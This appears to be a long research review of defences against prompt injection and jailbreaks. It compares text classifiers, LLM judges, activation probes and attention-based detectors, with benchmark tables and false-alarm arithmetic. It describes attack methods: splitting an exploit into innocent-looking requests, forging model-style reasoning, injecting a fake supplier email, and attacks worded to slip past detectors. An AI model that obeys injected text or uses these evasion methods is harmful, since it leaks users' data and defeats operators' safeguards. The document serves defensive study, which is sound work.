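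Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A retrained classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one technique Anthropic had already studied, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

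People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on chemistry, explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help, and that this one did not. Written rules make such disputes easier to settle, but someone still has to judge how much detail breaks them.

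Anthropic used a probe followed by a classifier to screen cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs tested this system for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they divided an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, without telling the model the target or the goal. In four of the ten, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

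No question or answer in those sessions broke a rule on its own. The harm came from combining them elsewhere, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the finished attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the breaks less serious, but it doesn't report testing this. It concludes that jailbreaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

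OpenAI also uses classifiers in its products, but its published jailbreak scores mostly measure the model without them. The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) excludes the production classifiers and grades each answer by how much it would help someone cause harm. OpenAI tests prompt injection separately, and grading those tests also requires knowing what the model was supposed to be doing.

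### Requests that differ only in purpose

Even for jailbreaks, written rules work best when a request is clearly harmful or clearly benign. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It prohibits everyone from building ransomware, because criminals gain far more from it than defenders do, and it allows fixing known flaws. Dual-use work falls in between, such as breaking into a network to test it, which is legitimate only if the owner has agreed.

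In biology too, a classifier can recognise that a request concerns a dangerous pathogen, but the text may not show whether the person wants a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic blocks most of this work on its public Fable models and leaves it to the vetted-access programmes. This hinders honest biologists and security testers, but most people never need this kind of help, and those who do can often use a weaker model in the meantime. An email assistant can't take the same approach, because blocking all outgoing email would make it useless to everyone.

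### One classifier, two attacks

Suppose a company checks everything its assistant produces with one output classifier. A user invents a story in which a chemist teaches an apprentice, and the assistant starts to explain how to produce a nerve agent. The classifier stops the answer without any information about the user or the story, because the answer contains production steps and a rule forbids them for everyone.

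Later, an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's email. In one message, someone who appears to be a supplier asks for the March invoice to be sent to a new accountant at an outside address. The assistant writes a call to the email tool with the address, the attachment and a polite note. The classifier has no rule against this, because employees routinely forward invoices to accountants.

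| Information | Weapon instructions | Injected request to forward an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Forbidden for every user | Forwarding invoices is allowed |
| Output alone | Production steps | An address, an attachment and a polite note |
| Output and conversation | Can also reveal a disguised answer | The employee's request, and the email that prompted the action |
| Still missing | Usually nothing | Whether the employee wants this person to have the invoice |

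Suppose a company's AI assistant forwards 1,000 invoices a month, two of them to attackers, and the tool calls all look alike. A classifier that reads only the output will give stolen and legitimate invoices similar scores, so its AUROC will be about 0.5, no better than guessing. The company could stop both thefts by blocking all forwarding, but it would also block the 998 invoices that employees wanted to send.

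If the employee had asked only for a summary, reading the whole conversation would help, because forwarding anything would go beyond the request. But this employee asked the assistant to deal with the email, which could well include sending an invoice. To find out whether the new accountant is genuine, the company would have to check its supplier records or call the supplier on a number it already has.

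## Tests of detectors that read the text

A detector is a program that reads each text before the assistant does and looks for planted instructions. This is faster than phoning a supplier to check a message, which takes minutes, and an assistant may read hundreds of texts a day. A detector also needs no change to the model and no record of who wrote what. But it relies on wording alone, so it works only to the extent that attacks are worded differently from ordinary messages.

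### How a small detector works

Most of these detectors are classifiers, small language models trained to label text rather than write it. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) published a complete recipe for one. They started with DeBERTa, a general-purpose model, and collected about 61,000 clean texts and 15,700 attacks, mostly from 20 public datasets. A training program ran each text through the classifier, compared the output with the correct label and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. After three passes through the collection, the classifier could score any text of up to 512 tokens from 0 (clean) to 1 (attack).

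The software around the agent runs the classifier on every tool output. If the score is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the software adds the output to the context window. Otherwise, it drops the output, or stops the task and asks a person. Each check took about 15 milliseconds in Li and Liu's tests.

Some detectors cover jailbreaks as well as injections. Meta's original Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has one label for jailbreaks and another for instructions in third-party data. Separate labels help because the two attacks turn up in different places. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues point out in *PromptShield* (2025) that people who type straight into a chatbot are unlikely to attack themselves, so an injection detector should almost never raise an alarm on their messages. They suspect that detectors that confuse the two attacks raise more false alarms. Such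 false alarms would matter most to a model provider that screens all its customers' traffic, much of which is ordinary chat.

### Asking a larger model to judge

The alternative to a small classifier is a judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to look for injections. It needs no special training, and it can compare the tool output with the user's request, which most small classifiers are not given.

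A judge can also produce a score. The program asks the model a yes-or-no question and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 30% and "no" has 10%, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, also had the judge quote the planted passage, so that software could remove it and give the agent the rest. They tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used simulation of an agent with email, banking, travel and messaging tools. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the defence missed 0.13% of attacked outputs and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from about 55% to zero. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so a model that often obeyed injections could still find them when asked. As the judge, GPT-3.5, an older model, missed 16% of injections.

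Judges are much slower, however. GPT-4o took almost eight seconds per check in Li and Liu's measurements, about 500 times as long as a small classifier. An attacker can also plant text meant to manipulate the judge.

Known-answer detection is meant to exploit that weakness. The detector gives a model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the basic version on 991 texts from attacks on web agents, and it caught none.

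### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Developers often choose a detector by its score on collections of prompts and documents. But an agent's detector mostly reads records, lists and confirmations, which look quite different. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared fifteen detectors and two judges on this second kind of material.

The test needed tool outputs that were certain to be clean. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the 339 results, none of which contained an attack. Liu then planted attacks wherever the simulation lets an outsider write, ran the same calls again and compared the two sets of results. For example, Liu labelled a calendar lookup as injected if it returned an event with an extra sentence in its description, and a bank balance as clean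 if it came back unchanged. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching for the attack's exact words, but it labelled many attacked outputs as clean because AgentDojo reformats long texts.

Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

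The two false-alarm columns in the table use each detector's default threshold. The last three columns show the share of attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold so that 1% of clean items raised an alarm. Liu chose these thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the detectors.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
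|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
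| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so the two are in effect one detector. PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent simulations but caught little more than a third of the BIPIA attacks.

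Liu used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so choosing a detector for an AgentDojo-like assistant by its BIPIA score would be about as good as choosing at random. Between the two agent simulations it was 0.28, which means that roughly 64% of pairs of detectors came in the same order on both. With only fifteen detectors, even that agreement could be due to chance.

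False-alarm rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two simulations. A company can also measure them easily by running a detector on its own tools' clean outputs, without inventing any attacks. Testing on ordinary prose would not be enough, since ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's clean outputs.

PIGuard's result on AgentDojo also shows how an AUROC can mislead. Its AUROC was 0.83, and at the default threshold it caught 73% of attacks but also flagged 20% of clean outputs. Many of those clean outputs had very high scores, including a message confirming a password change that scored 1.00. Getting false alarms down to 1% therefore meant raising the threshold above the scores of nearly all the attacks. Removing the field names from the outputs cut false alarms at the default threshold to 6.7%, but PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks when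 the threshold was set for 1% false alarms.

The judges were given the user's request, yet the best small classifiers beat them on both simulations. Liu used only one judge prompt and fairly small models, so a larger model with a better prompt might do considerably better. Sheltron was the only classifier that could accept the user's request, and including it cut Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, and its developers may not have trained it for it.

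All the attacks came from published collections, and nobody adapted them to the detectors. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. The data included many attacks from BIPIA's training half, while Liu's main results used only attacks from the test half, so memorisation alone doesn't explain PIGuard's results. But PIGuard had trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks inserted in the same way.

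PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but in short prompts, not tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. Training on an attack apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it once the surrounding text was different. Only nine attacks were unfamiliar, though, so the comparison could easily miss a small benefit.

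The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five public datasets those injections came from and found none of the attack text used in the three tests. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs, and that whether the attacks share wording matters much less.

The audit alone is modest evidence for this. Only two of the detectors had published enough to check, and Liu's search could find only exact copies. Some results also don't fit well. Sheltron's training also included agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did much better, although its documentation doesn't mention such training.

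Experiments that change the training data support the conclusion more directly. In the WAInjectBench study, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on attacks hidden in forum posts and software issue reports. The classifier caught 90% of new attacks of that kind but none of any other kind.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a broader version of this experiment with 18 datasets. The classifiers read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, but they depended on their training data in the same way. With Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test items came from datasets it had trained on, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only clean text, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source, for instance by learning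 that anything resembling an old business email is clean.

The clean items in a test can cause the same problem. In November 2025, a Mozilla.ai blog post, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, compared open detectors and recommended PIGuard because of its BIPIA results. All the emails and tables in that comparison contained attacks, and the clean items were chat prompts from another collection, so no detector had to tell an attacked email from a clean one.

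Developers can also mislead themselves with tests they write. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for abrupt changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on a set of artificial attacks released with it, but found none of the attacks in 30 newly generated business documents.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate costs

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs may sound accurate, but nearly all the outputs an agent reads are clean. Let *b* be the share of outputs that contain an attack, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

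*bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose Horizon-Labs performed as well in a real company as it did on AgentDojo, catching 82% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of clean outputs. If one output in 1,000 contained an attack, 100,000 outputs would include 100 attacks, and the detector would flag 82 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean outputs, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. If one in 100 of the same 100,000 outputs contained an attack, the detector would flag 820 attacks and 990 clean outputs, and about 45% of its alarms would be real.

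Attacks are much rarer on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found them on one page in 124,000. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real. A company that attackers are targeting would face a higher rate, but can't know it in advance.

Tests with equal numbers of attacks and clean items hide this problem. In Mozilla.ai's email test, PIGuard caught 96% of attacks, and 79% of its alarms were real. Because half the items were clean, those figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the clean items. At the same error rates, if one item in 1,000 had been an attack, fewer than four in every 1,000 alarms would have been real.

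False alarms also accumulate during a task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs, and its errors are independent, a task with 20 clean outputs has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of finishing without an alarm. The detector would stop about 18% of such tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would stop about 2%.

False alarms aren't fully independent. A detector that flags password confirmations will block every task that includes one but may not block other tasks. AgentDojo's tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5% would have blocked about 70% of tasks of that length if its errors had been independent. It actually blocked 59.8%. By the same arithmetic, WAInjectBench estimates that a combination of detectors that wrongly flags 2.5% of comments and issue reports would flag about 15.5% of whole pages, which contain 6.7 such texts on average.

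Jacob and colleagues therefore judge detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that setting, their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, compared with 9.4% for Prompt Guard, the best earlier detector they tested. With one attack per 1,000 outputs, about 40% of their detector's alarms would be real. But they trained it on one part of their benchmark and tested it on another, so it may do worse on a company's own data, as PIGuard did outside BIPIA.

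When a detector raises an alarm, an operator can also run a slower check instead of blocking the output immediately. Google used a similar process to look for injections on the web. It first searched for suspicious phrases, then had Gemini assess whether the passage fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people review the results. Later checks can remove false alarms, but they can't catch an attack that the first filter missed.

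### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Early detectors often reacted to single words. To measure this, Li and Liu built a dataset called NotInject. They looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in clean text, such as "ignore", and had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, such as a programmer's question about whether a warning can be ignored.

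The original Prompt Guard let through only 0.9% of these sentences, compared with 57% for ProtectAI v2 and 87% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. In the same study, Prompt Guard caught 97% of attacks, the highest rate of any detector, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, including 73% of ordinary clean texts.

To find the words that triggered false alarms, Li and Liu ran each token in the classifier's vocabulary through the classifier by itself. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences with those words and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then let through 87% of NotInject sentences, up from 64%, and caught slightly more attacks than before. The same detector later flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, so retraining reduced the false alarms caused by trigger words but didn't prevent false alarms on an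 unfamiliar format.

A harder case is outside text containing an instruction that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, each with at least one helpful instruction that the agent had to read to finish the task. *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on a separate benchmark, classifies 42 of the 60 as leaving the action or its details open, so the agent has to decide them from what it finds during the task.

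With no attack and no detector, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. With PIGuard screening its tool outputs, it completed 10%, and with ProtectAI it completed none. Either detector also cut the attack success rate to under 2%, but mainly because the agents could hardly do anything. Results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar.

Prompt Guard 2 had the opposite problem. With it, GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and the difference from 53% is only four tasks. But attacks still succeeded in 27% of cases, compared with 38% without a detector. During attacks, the agent completed 21% of the users' tasks, compared with 56% without the detector, because the software discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed, whenever it found an injection. PromptArmor's method of removing only the planted passage might avoid some of this damage,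 but Li and colleagues did not test it.

A real product might do better than these percentages suggest. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed the test. A real assistant could ask the user whether to log in.

### Attacks that give no orders

Detectors have the most trouble with attacks that don't tell the model what to do. Of the 991 malicious texts in WAInjectBench, 390 contained no explicit instruction. Some were misleading image captions, which attackers produced by subtly altering product photos. Others came from hidden page elements designed to get an agent to enter the user's personal details. The best detector caught 8% of the captions, and no detector caught any of the hidden elements. Prompt Guard had similar trouble with emails that merely claimed the assistant had authority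 to act.

The PromptArmor judge, running on GPT-4o, caught 28% of all the malicious texts, whereas the same judge and model had caught over 99% on AgentDojo. In the newer test it still caught over 90% of some kinds of attack with clear instructions, so the different mix of attacks probably explains much of the gap. When the researchers rewrote one group of attacks to remove the explicit instructions but keep their purpose, the judge's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

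Text detectors can miss an attack even when it contains an explicit instruction. WAInjectBench also included 216 malicious pop-ups with such an instruction surrounded by other text, and the text detectors caught at most 1% of them. GPT-4o caught 75% when given screenshots of the pages, presumably because a pop-up changes a page's appearance more than its wording.

Liu found a related gap in BIPIA. Some of its attacks are instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task, such as answering a different question. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA's format, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and each of the others caught 20% or less. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of another group of attacks, which were meant to change how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt for the judge covered actions and tasks the user hadn't requested, so the judge may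 not have counted a change to the answer.

Hand-written rules have the same weakness. Munirathinam tested an open-source set of search patterns on more than 8,000 attacks from three collections. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones without such wording.

### The case for detectors

Detectors may still be worth using, because some attacks are crude and a small classifier needs only a few milliseconds of computing. A developer can add one to a product without retraining the model, and can replace it when a better one comes out. At their default thresholds, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 1% of clean outputs on the two agent simulations. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, they caught between 58% and 69% of attacks.

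These tools are also well suited to detecting the injections found on public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, and that 99% tried to override the model's task directly. Their search favoured obvious attacks, but it shows that thousands of easily recognised ones are already online.

Willison thinks a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" for security, because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data. This argument is persuasive when someone is targeting a particular company and can keep trying. It is weaker for a trap planted on a web page for any agent that visits, because the person who planted it may never learn which agents blocked it, and each blocked attempt prevents a theft.

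The harm a missed attack could do matters more than the average detection rate. A company might reasonably rely on a detector to protect an assistant that only summarises public web pages. But if the company let the assistant make payments because it had a detector, the extra access could do more harm than the detector prevents. Liu recommends using even the best detectors only alongside limits on what untrusted text can make an agent do.

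## Measurements inside the model

A text detector uses only the wording of an email. A model that reads the email also computes activations, internal numbers that may differ when the email contains an attack. A program that reads these activations could flag the attack before the model writes anything. But the activations can contain information about an attack even when the model does what the attacker wants, so researchers also have to work out what the activations mean.

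### Linear probes and attention scores

A language model processes text in layers, each with its own activations for every token. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, each with 2,560 activations per token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, 0.5 and −1, and a probe had weights of 1, −2 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the constant gives 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which the standard conversion, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), turns into a 73% probability of an attack. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, as they do with a text classifier. Probes can also use changes in activations. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes an early detector that compares a model's activations before and after the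 model reads outside text.

Attention scores measure which earlier text the model draws on as it prepares its next word. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. *Attention Tracker* (2024) describes certain heads that shift weight from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. According to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026), Attention Tracker's public code calculates a head's focus score by dividing its weight on the user's task by its combined weight on the task and the outside text.

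If an attention head puts 0.30 of its attention on the task and 0.10 on a clean email, with the rest on role markers, its focus score is 0.75. If an injection changes those weights to 0.12 and 0.28, the score falls to 0.30. The detector averages the scores of the heads that react most clearly to attacks and raises an alarm when the average is low.

### Role confusion

Role tags are supposed to show the model whose words it is reading. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to test whether they do.

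The researchers trained the probes on passages from web pages, putting each passage under five different tags: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text has its own role.) The words were identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only how the tag itself changed the activations. In ordinary conversations, style varies with the tag. Text under the user's tag tends to look like questions, for instance, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to recognise questions instead of the tag.

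The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that the style of the text affected the results more than its tag did. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user's tag. In the last case, the probes gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

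Ye and colleagues found the same thing when they took users' words from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool output, as if they had come from a web page. Across four models, the probes still gave these words a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's.

Ye and colleagues attacked six OpenAI models with harmful requests accompanied by text in the style of the model's own reasoning. Without the added text, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the attack success rate averaged about 60%, ranging from 17% for the most resistant model to over 80% for several others. Absurd justifications in the added text worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers reworded the text to remove the reasoning style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

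Rewording can change more than style, so this comparison doesn't prove that the models mistook the text for their own reasoning. Separate evidence comes from a test in which an agent had to summarise web pages that each contained the same command to leak a file, introduced in one of 212 ways. The researchers measured how strongly the agent's activations represented the command as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers took the readings before the agent had written anything, and the readings predicted success even among introductions that claimed the same role.

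Role confusion can explain both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a chat jailbreak, the model can give a user's text the same authority as its own reasoning, and act on it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, the model can give a stranger's text the same authority as the user's.

The explanation doesn't cover every attack. A jailbreaker who tells a story about a chemist doesn't need to imitate a more trusted role, and Ye and colleagues limit their claim to jailbreaks that imitate one. An email that falsely announces a colleague's new address can also fool a model that correctly treats it as an email.

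Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' prediction that defence will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. Developers can train a model to distrust forged reasoning, but Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own will have to distrust both. They found a similar problem with system prompts. The further into the context window a token was, the less the activations represented it as part of the system prompt, and inserting more system tags made no difference. This may be why long system prompts become less effective.

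### Holding the information and acting on it

Role probes measure whose words a text resembles. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to test more directly whether the latest tool output contains an injection. They ran eight open models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. They labelled each tool output by whether it contained an attack, regardless of whether the model followed the attack's instructions.

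The probes read the activations just before the model began its reply. They had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. Probes also worked on versions of two models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The information therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and later safety training isn't needed to produce it.

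Yet several of these models often obeyed the attacks. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) report that in 47.0% of these turns, the model mentioned the risk in its written reasoning but then acted without guarding against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

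Dong and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding a short warning to the model's reasoning whenever the probe raised an alarm. On a set of difficult attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Adding the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

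The probe wasn't always necessary. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, attaching a plain reminder to every tool output, without a probe, reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0.1%, and the completion rate was almost the same as with the probe-triggered warning. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate with the plain reminder was still 18.2%.

The probes also detect different things in different models. The researchers compared each probe's scores with the model's answers to 128 statements about its situation. The statement that a risk of prompt injection was present was never the best match. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. Such a probe might also flag helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in. However, the Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on about 15,000 items from two other simulations. Most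 of these items came from AgentDyn, whose tasks depend on helpful instructions of this kind.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues looked for the point at which this information starts to affect behaviour. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service assistant and had simulated users try to override it, a kind of attack some developers call direct injection. A probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first.

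In cases where the model had obeyed, the researchers then replaced the activations of the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, with the average from cases where the model had resisted. Up to layer 18 this had little effect. At layer 24 it turned obedience into resistance about nine times in ten, far more often than random changes of the same size did. The early layers therefore held information about the attack well before the layer where this intervention could reliably change the response.

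The split was less clear in other settings. On more varied attacks from two public collections, the replacement worked only about 12% of the time. With 600 injections in retrieved documents, replacing the activations with the average from resisted injections worked no better than a random change. A single replacement also failed to control agents' behavior, perhaps because that behavior depends on many tokens written over several steps.

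### Presence, recognition and control

Suppose a model is summarising a stranger's email that tells it to forward the sales figures. The injection is present as soon as the email enters the context window. The model recognises the injection if its activations or written reasoning represent it as an attack. The injection takes control if the model forwards the figures. Qwen3-8B often recognised injections without guarding against them. A model can also ignore an injection without recognising it, by just writing the summary.

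Gupta and Tembey tested five methods of reading a model's internal state on successful and failed attacks. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt contained a task followed by outside content, such as a support ticket to summarise. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the response had followed the attacker's instruction, which happened 800 times with Qwen and 569 times with Gemma. The researchers then compared the successful and the failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 clean prompts.

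*PIShield* (2025) describes a probe trained to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. Another method uses J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates activations into words the model is ready to use. The researchers looked among those words for ones related to attacks. The figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
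|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the task relative to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Whether the model has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | How much the outside text resembles a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | Words related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
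| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

With both models, Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks and PIShield did best on failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and therefore refuse it, so the injection sets off PIShield and then fails. A subtler injection may leave a weaker trace for PIShield to detect while drawing the model's attention away from the task.

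A single overall score hides this difference. Across all 2,000 Gemma attacks, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.935 and Attention Tracker had 0.707. A company that chose by those figures would pick PIShield, which was worse at finding the attacks that worked.

However, the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so their wording or length may explain part of the pattern. The researchers had also strengthened some failed attacks by adding the same kind of directive to each, and replaced the originals with the versions that succeeded. These made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might have reacted to the added directive. They made up only 7% on Qwen, where the pattern was similar, so the directive can't fully explain it. A cleaner experiment would use attacks that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail with identical wording.

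Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, provide stronger evidence for the distinction because they trained one probe to detect injections (the presence probe) and another to predict which would succeed (the outcome probe). Both probes used measurements of how the model divided its attention between the instructions and the outside text. The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. But Gupta and Tembey report that its scores predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the outcome probe. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe relied on about 10 attention heads per task and the outcome probe on 100 to 300, most of them different.

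The distinction affects how much useful work a defence blocks. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of texts under a weakly worded system prompt and resisted 322 of 500 attacks without help. The presence probe alone would have blocked all 322, even though the model would have completed the user's task correctly. When the software blocked a text only if both probes flagged it, it stopped about 40 of the 322 and let 8 successful attacks through.

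Letting a resisted injection pass is riskier in an agent, because the model may ignore the injected text while writing a summary but then save it to memory, where it can affect a later task. An operator might therefore let the agent finish the summary, but prevent it from saving the injected text and record the attempt.

Known-answer detection, which checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret word, also depends on the injection taking control of the model. Qin and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.98 on two models that were easy to hijack but only 0.5 on three that were not, because the resistant models repeated the word whether or not an injection was present.

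### Formats, datasets and determined attackers

Attention Tracker's good results came from prompts with a clearly marked task and a single piece of outside content. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on AgentDojo, where tool outputs are long and structured, and it did little better than guessing with most model families. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact scores are uncertain. A long tool output can lower the focus score even when it contains no injection. If the user's task has 20 tokens and a head gives each of them 50 times as much weight as a token of tool output, a clean output of 200 tokens gives a focus score of 20 ÷ (20 + 4), or 0.83. A clean output of 2,000 tokens gives 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 0.33, which could look like an attack.

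Kawasaki and Lee improved the detector by weighting each head according to how well it had separated attacks from clean text in training. But the improvement depends on having training examples from the kind of agent the detector will protect.

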